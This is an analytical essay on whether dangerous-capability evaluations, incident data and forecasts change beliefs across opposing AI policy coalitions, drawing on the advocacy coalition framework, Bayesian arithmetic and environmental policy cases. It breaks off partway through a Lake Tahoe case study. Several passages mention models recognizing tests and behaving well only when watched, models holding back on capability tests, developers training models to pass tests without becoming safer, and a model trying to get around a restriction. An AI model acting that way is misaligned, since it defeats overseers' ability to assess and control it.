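# Do technical evaluation results change minds across opposing AI policy coalitions?

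## AI policy coalitions and the technical evidence they argue over

People who disagree about how governments should handle artificial intelligence increasingly argue over the same technical evidence: tests of what AI systems can do, records of what has gone wrong, and forecasts of what will come next. Scholars of public policy have long asked whether such evidence changes minds across a political divide or whether each side just reads it as confirming what it already believed. Asking this about AI requires knowing who the sides are, which of their beliefs are in dispute, and what would count as a change of mind. Much of the vocabulary comes from a theory of policymaking that its founders developed by studying other subjects.

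### Coalitions and the three layers of belief

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, partly because they thought existing theories neglected the role of scientific and technical information. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt define an advocacy coalition as a group of actors who share core beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their behavior in a nontrivial way. Groups that agree but don't coordinate are not a coalition, nor are groups that sign a joint letter because they want the same bill for unrelated reasons.

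The framework has three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies to every policy area and rarely gives up, such as the view that the state should leave markets alone until someone has demonstrated harm. Policy core beliefs are basic positions on one area, such as the view that government should restrain the companies building the most capable AI. The lowest layer, secondary beliefs, covers particular facts, causes and policy instruments, such as the belief that a given model can break into a company's network without human help, or that mandatory audits would work better than licenses.

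People use these beliefs to filter what they hear, and the framework predicts that they will give up a secondary belief before they admit a weakness in the policy core. Suppose an opponent of AI regulation learns that a model can break into networks. The framework predicts that this person will accept the finding but still oppose regulation, now arguing that defenders can use the same model to find their own weaknesses first. When policy core beliefs are in dispute, the lineup of allies and opponents should also stay stable for a decade or so, though Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed findings on that.

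Conflict also tends to make each side exaggerate the power and malice of its opponents, which the framework calls the devil shift. Labels such as "doomer" contain a good deal of this exaggeration and are a poor guide to what anyone believes.

### The camps in American AI policy

The most current classification of the American camps is *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a practitioner's guide from the Higher Ground Institute. It distinguishes six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills. The labels are Gage's own, and a coarser division into four camps is enough to follow the technical evidence.

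Those who want few rules and fast development argue that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects large incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Their largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described President Trump that September as having no interest in dystopian risks, which fits poorly with his administration's turn to testing advanced models that year.

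A second camp worries most about catastrophe. Its members think that advanced AI could cause harm too severe to recover from, and that frontier companies therefore need binding rules before the harm occurs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in this camp. In the September edition of *The AI Factions*, Gage describes a split within the camp: purists around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want development shut down, and some of them consider Anthropic hypocritical for building what it warns about.

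People focused on present harms point to discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, job loss, and chatbots that hurt children. Some of them worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes similar fears on the populist right, that AI will displace workers and give a tiny elite vast power, along with concern for families and local communities. Child-safety groups agree that companies should be held responsible for harm but disagree about remedies. Fairplay and Encode want age checks, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

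The national security camp judges AI by its effect on the balance of power, above all with China. Its members want the United States to keep its lead and to learn what a model can do in cyberattacks or weapons design before an adversary does. Gage doesn't treat them as a separate faction, and has some reason not to, since the China argument can support either moving faster or imposing more control. A test showing that a model is good at hacking could lead one member to demand faster military deployment and another to demand tighter limits on who may use it.

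Campaign spending is some evidence that these groups coordinate as well as agree. By Gage's count, AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections, with $27.9 million coming from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from AI Safety and AI Populist committees. The campaign-finance tracker behind those figures groups the last two as "pro-safety", although they disagree about what the danger is. Gage observes that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, while to the Tech Right it can mean disguised regulatory capture. An evaluation that matters greatly to someone using the word in one sense may be irrelevant to an ally using it in another.

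The coalitions don't divide neatly by party. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had taken the same side as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the right between technology-minded libertarians such as Elon Musk and the nationalist populists of Trump's base. Bannon called the struggle over AI "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" in an interview for Mitchell's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (2026). Democrats are split between compromise and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground with libertarian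 Republicans on surveillance.

### How academic studies draw the coalitions

Academic studies divide the coalitions more or less finely depending on their method. In a conference paper on the Biden years, Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author found two American coalitions, "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal rules, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter ones. They concluded that the first group had moved policy toward its position.

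In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied an earlier period, when the coalitions had barely formed. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Cooperation was common at first, when neither party was yet identified with the issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Opportunities for cooperation shrank as AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, lobbying became better organized, and mild measures gave way to stronger ones. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted took part, so the survey is rough evidence, but the case studies support the same conclusion. If the account is right, legislators were more receptive to expert evidence before the coalitions settled than they are now.

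In Europe, some companies and civil society groups hold similar views on AI policy, and civil society is itself divided. In the master's thesis *What Survives Legalisation*, Lake (2026) scored submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI by the beliefs they expressed, then grouped similar ones by computer, which produced six clusters. The largest focused mainly on workable governance, standards and risk assessment, and included companies, universities, campaigners and public authorities. The rights-oriented cluster drew most heavily on deep core beliefs. Lake warns that the method identifies similar opinions but does not show coordination, so the clusters may not be coalitions under the framework's definition. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) finds a division within civil society between established digital-rights groups and newer, US-based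 organizations concerned with existential risk.

China is a harder case for a theory built on open political competition, though its policy is less monolithic than outsiders often suppose. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argued that the country's AI plans arose largely from domestic players competing for resources. *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) uses Chinese news coverage from 2013 to 2023 to map the coalitions. It reports that the dominant coalition's policy core changed from using AI to upgrade domestic industry to using it to lead global governance in competition with the United States. The framework expects policy core beliefs to last. This one changed after central and local government had taken a larger part in the debate, and there is no suggestion that a technical finding caused the change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the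 Crossroads*, do see a role for one sort of factual judgment. They argue that the balance between control and growth shifts with how China's leaders rate the country's technology and economy.

### Three kinds of technical evidence

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm or help someone do it. Testers may let a model act on a simulated computer network, or measure uplift, which is how much access to the system improves a person's performance. Such a test can show that a system has an ability under particular conditions, but not how often people will use that ability for harm. If the system fails the task, that may mean only that the testers did not draw out an ability it has.

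Incident data are records of harms and near misses involving AI systems in actual use. They can establish that a kind of harm occurs, but calculating how often it occurs also requires knowing how many cases go unreported and how much the systems are used. Incident data also do not cover unprecedented disasters.

Forecasts assign probabilities to defined future events. They can show what someone expects precisely enough for others to score it later, but they are not evidence that the expectation is sound until enough of the outcomes are known.

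Opposing coalitions do not necessarily start from the same evidence, so a finding can fail to change minds in the opposing coalition because nobody there has read it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Furnas and colleagues on congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5 percent of the scientific papers cited were cited by both parties' sides. *Honest Brokers* itself covers 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources.

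### What counts as a changed mind

"Changing one's mind" can mean changing at least four things: private probability (how likely a person thinks a claim is), stated belief (what they are willing to say in public), policy position (what they think government should do), and action (a vote, signature, donation or decision about a product). A study that measures one of these may reveal little about the others.

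A senator might read an evaluation and privately raise their estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled attack on the power grid from 5 to 20 percent. The senator might then say nothing because the party's donors dislike such talk, or describe the danger in a speech but still oppose regulation, arguing that federal agencies would handle it badly. A legislator could also vote for a testing bill without changing any beliefs, because constituents are angry about data centers. Votes are therefore weak evidence of learning, though they are easy to observe. Under the framework, policy-oriented learning requires a lasting change in thought or behavioral intention that results from experience, so a vote cast under pressure does not count, nor does alarm that fades in a week.

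When two sides see the same evidence, their views can move closer together (convergence), move in the same direction and stay apart (parallel shift), or move further apart (divergence). Telling these patterns apart takes some care with the arithmetic. Let a skeptic put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and a worried colleague put it at 40 percent. Both read a test result, and both judge it twice as likely to occur if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' rule each of them should multiply the odds by it:

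posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The skeptic's odds go from 2:98 to 4:98, or about 4 percent, and the colleague's go from 40:60 to 80:60, or about 57 percent. They agree completely about what the evidence means, and both double their odds, yet the gap between them grows from 38 percentage points to 53, which looks like divergence. Views can converge because worried people become less worried or because skeptics become more worried, so a study that counts only increases in worry will miss the first kind of convergence.

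### Causes, forecasts and values

No test result will settle a conflict of values, so whether evidence could help depends on what the disagreement is about. In *Why They Disagree* (2026; first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out which kind of disagreement the AI debate contains. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast's long interviews with prominent AI researchers and executives from 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for where the two were incompatible. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain if the others were resolved.

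People make many factual claims, so we would expect them to disagree about some facts by chance. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of roots | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
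| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

On existential risk and on jobs, the two sides disagree mainly about how things work and what will happen. Values matter less than their place in the arguments would suggest. In the debate about AI and human relationships, causal disputes were again prominent, but disputes over values and definitions also appeared more often than expected. Neither excess was statistically significant, because there were so few arguments on that topic. In the interviews, for example, Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI relieves loneliness, while the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the good her measurements are supposed to capture. He does not dispute the measurements themselves, so a larger trial would not answer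 his objection.

These findings call for caution because podcast guests are not legislators or lobbyists, and, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that produced their opinions. Speakers also often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises, and any values they missed would make the debate look more empirical than it is. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the accuracy of the extraction, but it is less reassuring about values that neither the students nor the models noticed. Koçak and colleagues also point to a months-long project in which opposing experts debated AI risk directly. That project also traced the dispute to causes and forecasts, but the experts' views converged little.

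The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence can help, because evidence can in principle change causal claims and forecasts. But they may still be hard to change, since a causal belief can belong to the policy core. For example, "companies will keep advanced AI under control without being forced to" is a claim about cause and effect, and a whole political program depends on it. I think technical evaluations face another, more serious difficulty.

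Evaluations mostly establish facts about current AI, which the two sides dispute least relative to how often they cite them. In their interviews, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. A test of today's model bears on those questions only with an added assumption about what that model implies for later ones, and that assumption is also disputed.

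## When theory expects opponents to learn from the same evidence

Two bodies of theory predict what happens when opponents read the same technical finding. The advocacy coalition framework treats learning as a political event that depends on how heated the conflict is, where the two sides meet and what kind of problem they are arguing about. Probability theory starts with the individual reader and gives a rule for how much a finding should change that person's beliefs, given what they already believed and how much they trust whoever reported it.

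Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith stated the framework's expectations as five hypotheses. Weible and Nohrstedt report that researchers have tested those about conflict and forums most often, and those about natural systems and brokers least. Field studies have produced mixed results on whether opponents learn from each other, and some evidence that learning inside a coalition reinforces its members' existing beliefs. Ingold, Nohrstedt and Weible propose updates to the hypotheses in *Assessing the Past and Planning the Future*. The hypotheses are better read as informed conjectures than as laws.

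### Conflict, technical resources and the devil shift

According to the framework, opponents are most likely to learn from each other when the conflict between them is of middling intensity. If there is hardly any conflict, neither side pays attention to the other, because more pressing matters take up its time. If the conflict is fierce, each side reads the other's evidence in order to refute it. Somewhere between, the opponent is threatening enough to be worth hearing, and a concession does not yet feel like a defeat. Plotted on a graph, learning rises with conflict and then falls, like an upside-down U. The simplest curve of that shape is

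learning = a × conflict − b × conflict²

which peaks where conflict equals a/2b. The hypothesis supplies no values for a and b, and no scale on which to measure conflict. This is a real weakness, since a researcher who finds no learning can always say afterwards that the conflict was too fierce, or too mild.

When conflict is fiercest, the devil shift, the tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice, makes matters worse. The framework explains it with an assumption from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, that people remember losses more than gains. An advocate who has won five votes and lost five will mostly remember the defeats. Overestimating the threat gives allies a reason to coordinate more closely, which in turn gives the other side reason for alarm. People who think their opponents are powerful and unscrupulous will also suspect a maneuver behind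 any technical report or test result from them.

Besides moderate conflict, learning requires both coalitions to have the technical resources to take part in the debate. It also depends on which beliefs are in dispute. Under the framework, learning is likely when important secondary beliefs of the two sides conflict, or when a secondary belief of one side conflicts with a core belief of the other, but not when the conflict is between core beliefs. Whether government should restrain AI developers or leave them alone is therefore a poor candidate for learning. Whether a particular model can break into a hospital's network without human help is a better one, because it is a narrow factual question that matters to both sides.

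In AI, developers hold the models, most of the computing power and the records of how people use their products. An outside critic can dispute a published result but often cannot rerun the test. This hypothesis gives little reason to expect learning from a debate in which one side has to trust the other's data.

The level of conflict is harder to judge. The $72.3 million that AI-focused committees spent on the 2026 midterms suggests that it is high, but the Senate's 99–1 vote on the state-law moratorium suggests that the opposing sides were not yet firmly set a year earlier. Conflict may also vary by question and by pair of camps. People who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about discrimination may have little conflict with each other, so that the obstacle to learning is inattention, even while both are in fierce conflict with the Tech Right.

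In *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, Weible (2008) distinguishes three uses of expert information: learning, in which findings slowly change beliefs; instrumental use, in which a decision follows directly from research; and political use, in which people cite research to justify a position they already hold. He predicts that political use will dominate where coalitions compete bitterly. Experts then become central allies of one coalition and central opponents of the other, and both sides exploit uncertainty. Where coalitions disagree but still cooperate, he predicts more instrumental use and more learning between them.

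Weible adds that a cooperative policy area can turn adversarial when participants arrive from a competing area. Something like this happened in the state legislatures that Jacobson and colleagues studied.

### A forum that opponents cannot afford to skip

The framework also predicts that learning is more likely when a forum is prestigious enough to force professionals from different coalitions to take part, and when professional norms dominate the discussion. Specialists take part because they would lose standing if they stayed away. Those with common analytical training share some idea of what counts as a fair comparison or an unsupported inference, so anyone who makes a bad argument loses some credibility among peers, even if allies applaud it.

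A congressional hearing meets the first condition better than the second. Witnesses have reason to come, but they speak to legislators and cameras and don't have to answer one another's technical objections. Weible similarly complains that traditional venues limit discussion by relying on hearings and testimony. He expects more from venues with face-to-face negotiation, transparent rules and inclusive participation. Inclusive participation is in some tension with the original hypothesis, because people with a stake in the issue may lack the common training on which professional norms depend. But if a venue admits only trained specialists, everyone outside it may reject their agreement.

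For AI, it is hard to say which profession's norms should dominate. A security researcher may think one working break-in settles the matter. An economist will want to know how often attackers would bother, and at what cost, and a civil-rights lawyer may think both have chosen the wrong harm. Coalitions may also disagree about a forum's prestige. A workshop hosted by a frontier developer, or by a foundation that funds safety research, could have great standing with one coalition and none with another. The hypothesis is about the professionals who attend, and it leaves open whether anyone in their coalitions will follow them. Former allies may come to see a persuaded skeptic as an opponent.

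### Accepted data and theory

Under the framework's notion of analytical tractability, problems with accepted quantitative data and theory should produce more learning than problems where the evidence is qualitative, subjective or missing. The reasoning is that when people are uncertain, they rely on what they already believe. A number that both sides accept reduces that uncertainty and is harder to deny.

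AI evaluations produce plenty of data, such as success rates on hacking tasks, but the hypothesis also requires accepted theory. To get from "the model completed 70 percent of the tasks" to "attacks on hospitals will become more common", someone has to assume how closely the tasks resemble real networks, how quickly defenders will adapt and how many criminals currently lack the skill. The sides may accept the 70 percent and disagree about each of these assumptions. The prediction is therefore favorable for a narrow claim about what a model did in a test, and much less favorable for the causal claims and forecasts that, as Koçak and colleagues found, divide optimists from pessimists.

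Weible argues that tractability depends more on the existing state of theory and method than on the problem itself. He therefore suggests treating it as a property of the experts, which he calls analytic compatibility, meaning how far the experts active in a policy area share theories and methods. He proposes academic discipline as a rough measure, and expects coalitions to listen more readily to experts whose way of analyzing a problem reinforces the coalitions' own beliefs.

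If the problem is intractable, opponents can only wait for the science to improve, but if the experts are incompatible, opponents could make progress sooner by designing a test together and agreeing on a method before anyone knows the result. Weible expects this kind of joint fact-finding in policy areas where coalitions cooperate, which are the areas that need it least.

### Natural systems, social systems and a model under test

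The framework predicts more learning about natural systems than about purely social or political ones, for two reasons. Many of the important variables in a natural system, such as a river's flow, don't respond strategically to a pending bill, whereas a company might change its behavior because of one. Controlled experiments are also easier in natural systems.

AI models are easier to experiment on than most natural systems. A tester can run the same model thousands of times, change one line of its instructions and compare the results, which nobody can do with a fishery or a national economy. The theory's prediction is unclear when it comes to strategic behavior, because a model that can recognize a test and behave differently during it is in some sense an active strategist, whether or not it has intentions. The developer is also a strategist, since once a test is well known, a company can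 train its model to score well on it without making the model any safer.

How much test recognition matters depends on what the test measures. If a model breaks into a network in a properly built test, it has that ability, whether or not it recognized the test. A failure proves little, and even less if the model may have held back. When testers want to know whether a model will obey its operator when nobody is watching, good behavior could mean that the model is obedient or that it detected it was being watched.

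Unlike a clean record of good behavior, a successful demonstration of ability therefore comes fairly close to a finding about a natural system. This favors alarming evidence over reassuring evidence, so learning should be easier for skeptics, who need to accept a demonstrated ability, than for the worried, who would need to accept an absence of danger. Whether the ability leads to harm also depends on attackers, defenders, companies and governments, all of which are fully strategic actors.

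### Brokers

Evidence can affect policy even if it persuades nobody in the opposing coalition. According to the framework's last learning hypothesis, accumulated technical information may do this, at least in the short run, by changing the views of policy brokers, who mainly want to limit conflict and reach a reasonable settlement. A broker has less to lose than an advocate by accepting an awkward finding because the broker's standing does not depend on either side being right. Brokers may also learn first and help the coalitions learn later.

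Possible brokers in American AI policy include committee chairs who need a bill that can pass, technical staff in federal agencies, and the faction that Gage calls Pragmatists. The framework identifies brokers by what they do rather than where they work, which is difficult when one company may develop a model, publish the tests of it and fund a political coalition. An agency official who changes a testing rule after reading an evaluation could be a broker who learned something from it, or an ally of the worried who used it as an opportunity.

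If the hypothesis is right, a government may tighten its rules soon after a striking result even though only two or three people in the middle changed their minds, so the tighter rules don't show that opponents of regulation changed theirs. The words "in the short run" matter because a coalition that never accepted the evidence may reverse the policy when it next has the power.

### The arithmetic of shared evidence

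Probability theory needs none of this political apparatus. Written out in full, the odds form of Bayes' rule is

P(danger | result) / P(no danger | result) = [P(result | danger) / P(result | no danger)] × [P(danger) / P(no danger)]

where the bar means "given", the first square brackets hold the likelihood ratio and the second hold the prior odds.

Suppose a worried person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and a skeptic puts it at 0.12 percent, figures that come from a forecasting project with groups from both camps. Suppose also that both agree a test result is five times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The worried person's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of about 55.6 percent. The skeptic's odds rise from about 0.0012 to 0.006, a probability of about 0.6 percent.

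The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55, but the worried person's odds are still about 208 times the skeptic's, because the test result multiplied both people's odds by the same number. On a logarithmic scale of odds, both have therefore moved the same distance. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, plot changes of belief on such a scale and cite several studies suggesting that people's sense of uncertainty often follows it.

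Further results of the same strength eventually bring the two together, provided that each is independent of the others once the truth is given.

| Independent results | Worried person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.6% | 55 |
| 2 | 86.2% | 2.9% | 83 |
| 3 | 96.9% | 13.1% | 84 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 42.9% | 56 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 79.0% | 21 |
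| 6 | Over 99.9% | 94.9% | 5 |

A researcher who interviewed these two people after the second result would report a growing disagreement, although both are reasoning correctly and moving toward agreement. The skeptic's view barely changes at first, then changes very quickly. However, the tests must be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. Six tests of similar models by similar methods may share the same flaw, in which case they provide much less evidence than six independent tests.

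### Distrust of the source

So far both people have taken the announced result at face value. Suppose now that an honest test would produce the alarming result with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, which gives the ratio of 5. The skeptic, however, thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the source would announce the result regardless, because alarm brings it funding or attention. What the skeptic has observed is an announcement, and its probability is

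if the danger is real: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

if it is not: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.1, and the skeptic's probability rises from 0.12 percent to 0.13 percent. The skeptic has reasoned correctly and need not dispute anything in the report. The devil shift affects this calculation because a person who exaggerates an opponent's malice will set the 80 percent too high.

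The skeptic's distrust does not weaken a reassuring result from the same source. The skeptic believes the source is biased toward alarm, and that bias cannot explain a report that it found nothing. The ratio for "found nothing" is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56, the same as for a fully trusted source. The worried, in turn, may suspect a company of declaring every product safe. If they think there is an 80 percent chance that it would do so whatever the evidence, its declaration has a ratio of about 0.92 and lowers their 20 percent only to 18.7 percent. The same finding from a trusted tester would have lowered it to 12.2 percent. Each camp should therefore learn most from sources that report against their own apparent interest.

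If the skeptic distrusts the source equally whether or not the danger is real, the ratio can fall toward 1 but never below it. It falls below 1 only if the skeptic thinks the source is more likely to raise the alarm when the danger is absent. This belief is plausible, because a company with a truly dangerous model might keep quiet for fear of regulators, while a company with an ordinary model might want investors to think it formidable, or want rules that burden its smaller competitors. Suppose the skeptic thinks the chance that the company would announce a danger regardless of the test is 30 percent if the danger is real and 80 percent if it is not. An announcement then has a probability of 0.65 if the danger is real and 0.82 if it is not, a ratio of 0.79. The skeptic's estimate of the danger falls to about 0.095 percent, while that of a worried reader who trusts the company rises to 55.6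 percent. If the chance in the dangerous case stays at 30 percent, the two readers' views diverge whenever the chance in the harmless case exceeds about 61 percent.

Independent replication makes the result persuasive again because the first source's motives cannot explain what a second laboratory finds. If the skeptic trusts that laboratory completely and its own test comes out alarming, the second report has a ratio of 5. Together the two reports have a ratio of about 5.5, which raises the skeptic's estimate from 0.12 percent to about 0.66 percent. Even in the perverse case, where the first report has a ratio of 0.79, the combined ratio is nearly 4, and the skeptic moves in the same direction as everyone else.

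How much a second announcement adds depends on whether the skeptic considers the two sources independent. Suppose two organizations share a motive, and the skeptic gives an 80 percent chance that both would announce the result regardless. Their joint announcement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which is lower than one of them achieved alone. Two honest tests that each had an even chance of finding something would both raise an alarm only a quarter of the time, so the skeptic suspects a campaign when both do. A group that wants to persuade opponents does better with one replication by someone the opponents chose than with any number of endorsements from its allies.

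A model that recognizes tests can damage evidence in a similar way, even if nobody is dishonest. In the earlier example, if a dangerous model notices the test 80 percent of the time and then behaves well, its chance of being caught misbehaving falls from 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as for a harmless model. The ratio is then 1, so neither a clean result nor an alarming one should change the mind of anyone who accepts those numbers. A worried person who believes this about current models can consistently refuse reassurance from behavioral tests, but cannot consistently cite a bad result from the same tests as evidence of danger.

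### When careful reasoners move apart

Jern and colleagues show that two people can read the same evidence and each rationally become more convinced of an opposing view, though psychologists have often treated this as a sign of irrationality. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

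Their general argument uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose two people agree on the diagram's structure and all its conditional probabilities, and differ only in their prior beliefs about the starting points. If every path to the data D runs through the disputed hypothesis H, the two must update in the same direction. If a third factor V can affect D by another path, they may properly move in opposite directions. Strict convergence, in which the skeptic's belief in H rises while the worried person's falls, is possible in the same structures as rational divergence, so anyone who accepts that strict convergence can be reasonable must accept that divergence can be too.

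They apply this to a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and each group became more convinced of its own view. In the reconstruction, Alice is 80 percent confident that the death penalty deters crime but sees only a 20 percent chance that expert opinion agrees with her. She also thinks that researchers who are wrong about the answer tend to find what they expect. Bob's probabilities are reversed. After reading one study on each side, Alice can attribute the unwelcome one to researcher bias, so her confidence in deterrence should rise from 80 to about 88 percent, while Bob's should fall from 20 to about 12. An opponent of AI regulation who believes that most safety researchers expect the worst, and a supporter who believes that industry scientists expect the best, might read a pair of conflicting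 evaluations in the same way.

In an experiment even closer to AI testing, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have thought breakdowns were inevitable and judged safety by whether they were contained, while opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of an unsafe plant. When an AI developer reports that its model tried to get around a restriction and that its monitoring caught the attempt, the report can be read in the same two ways.

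These are possible explanations, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants in those experiments reasoned this way. They show that divergence alone does not prove bias. The effect also does not depend on carefully chosen numbers. They generated random probabilities for three networks that allow divergence, 20,000 times in each simulation, and found divergence in 4.8 to 11.7 percent of trials.

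They also ran an experiment in which 417 people recruited online judged which of two classes of disease a patient had. Participants saw how common each of four diseases was and then received two contradictory test results. Based on these figures, some participants should have discounted one result and become more certain of their first diagnosis, some should have become less certain, and a control group should not have changed its view. When the experimenters reminded participants that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43 percent of those who should have become more certain did so, while 22 percent of the control group became more certain. Without the reminder, participants who should have become more certain most often became less certain. Jern and colleagues call this qualified support. The shifts went in the right direction on average, but many individuals did not change their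 certainty as they should have, and diagnosing an invented disease does not involve the loyalties of a political dispute.

CAS LMU's *Polarization and disagreement* points out that two people can diverge because of differences in background beliefs unrelated to the disputed topic, such as how reliable they think their sources are. Distrust is therefore a likely cause of divergence over AI evaluations, since most readers cannot judge the methods and have to rely on their opinion of the source.

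In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst raises an objection that limits how much these models can justify. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal their own estimate of their future rational opinion. The worried person from the example, who starts at 20 percent, should expect an alarming result with probability 0.18, which would raise them to 55.6 percent, and a clean one with probability 0.82, which would lower them to 12.2 percent. The weighted average is still 20 percent. Someone who expects to be more worried whatever the test shows should already be more worried.

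Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will drift, for instance when they join a politically uniform workplace. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that ideological sorting makes beliefs evolve in such predictable ways, and that models like the one by Jern and colleagues cannot account for this. He gives up the standard Bayesian assumptions rather than conclude that these people are irrational. For the study of AI evaluations, the more useful consequence is a check that applies to both camps. A person who treats an alarming result as proof of danger and a clean result as proof that the model is hiding something is not following Bayes' rule, and neither is a person who treats an alarming result as hype and a clean one as vindication.

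### Where the political and probabilistic accounts differ

Under both the probability account and the framework, an opponent of regulation will accept a solid hacking result long before abandoning the opposition. But the probability account gives no belief special protection. A surprising result most changes whichever belief the person held least firmly, and enough evidence should eventually change the others. Weible and Nohrstedt cite a field study that counts somewhat against the framework, because it found learning between opponents at the policy-core level, which was not expected under the framework.

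The two accounts differ more sharply about hostility. In Bayes' rule, bitterness between two camps matters only if it changes how much people trust a source or what they think a result means. If skeptics design a test, choose who runs it and agree beforehand on how to interpret the outcome, then under the probability account an alarming result should shift their views, however hostile the politics. The framework predicts that in a fierce conflict many of them will find a reason not to change their views. It also predicts that a standing forum would help by changing what people can say without embarrassment, whereas under the probability account a trusted replication could change minds without anybody meeting.

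The arithmetic supports the framework on brokers and adds another reason, which is their higher starting probability. An official who starts at 10 percent and accepts a likelihood ratio of 5 goes to about 36 percent, a rise of 26 points, while the skeptic at 0.12 percent rises by about half a point. If the official favors mandatory testing once the risk exceeds 25 percent, a single evaluation changes the policy and leaves the skeptics about where they were. That would not count as persuading the other side under either account, although the skeptic's half point would count fully as learning under the probability account.

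A researcher could separate the explanations by asking people, before a test, how likely they think each outcome is if the danger is real and if it is not, and how much they trust the testers. Suppose someone's answers imply that an alarming result is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If they see that result and do not change their view, they cannot explain this by a low prior or distrust, because their answers already took both into account.

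## Case studies from environmental and energy policy

Researchers who study real policy disputes can rarely survey both sides before the evidence arrives. More often they compare questionnaires from different years or ask people to recall their earlier views. Much of their work concerns the environment and energy, where conflicts can last for decades and governments have funded a lot of research to try to settle them.

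### Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, is known for its clear water, but the water had been growing steadily cloudier. In 1969 the two states and Congress created an agency to regulate development around the lake. According to Aquafornia's *Lake Tahoe*, the agency's 1984 plan drew lawsuits from opposing sides. Environmentalists and the state of California considered its standards inadequate, while property-rights advocates said the rules infringed on landowners. By 1997 the politics were more cooperative. The Water Education Foundation reported that businesses, environmental groups, government agencies and the Washoe Tribe jointly supported a presidential forum on protecting the lake.

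Koebele (2017) points out that supporters of this kind of policymaking often assume participants will learn as they deal with one another over time. Weible and Sabatier (2009), in *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, tested this assumption with questionnaires that people involved in the lake's water policy had answered in 1984, during the adversarial period, and in 2001, during the collaborative one. They compared the rival coalitions' beliefs about water quality and agreement with policy proposals, and examined whether people based their support for proposals on empirical beliefs drawn from science or on normative beliefs about what ought to happen.

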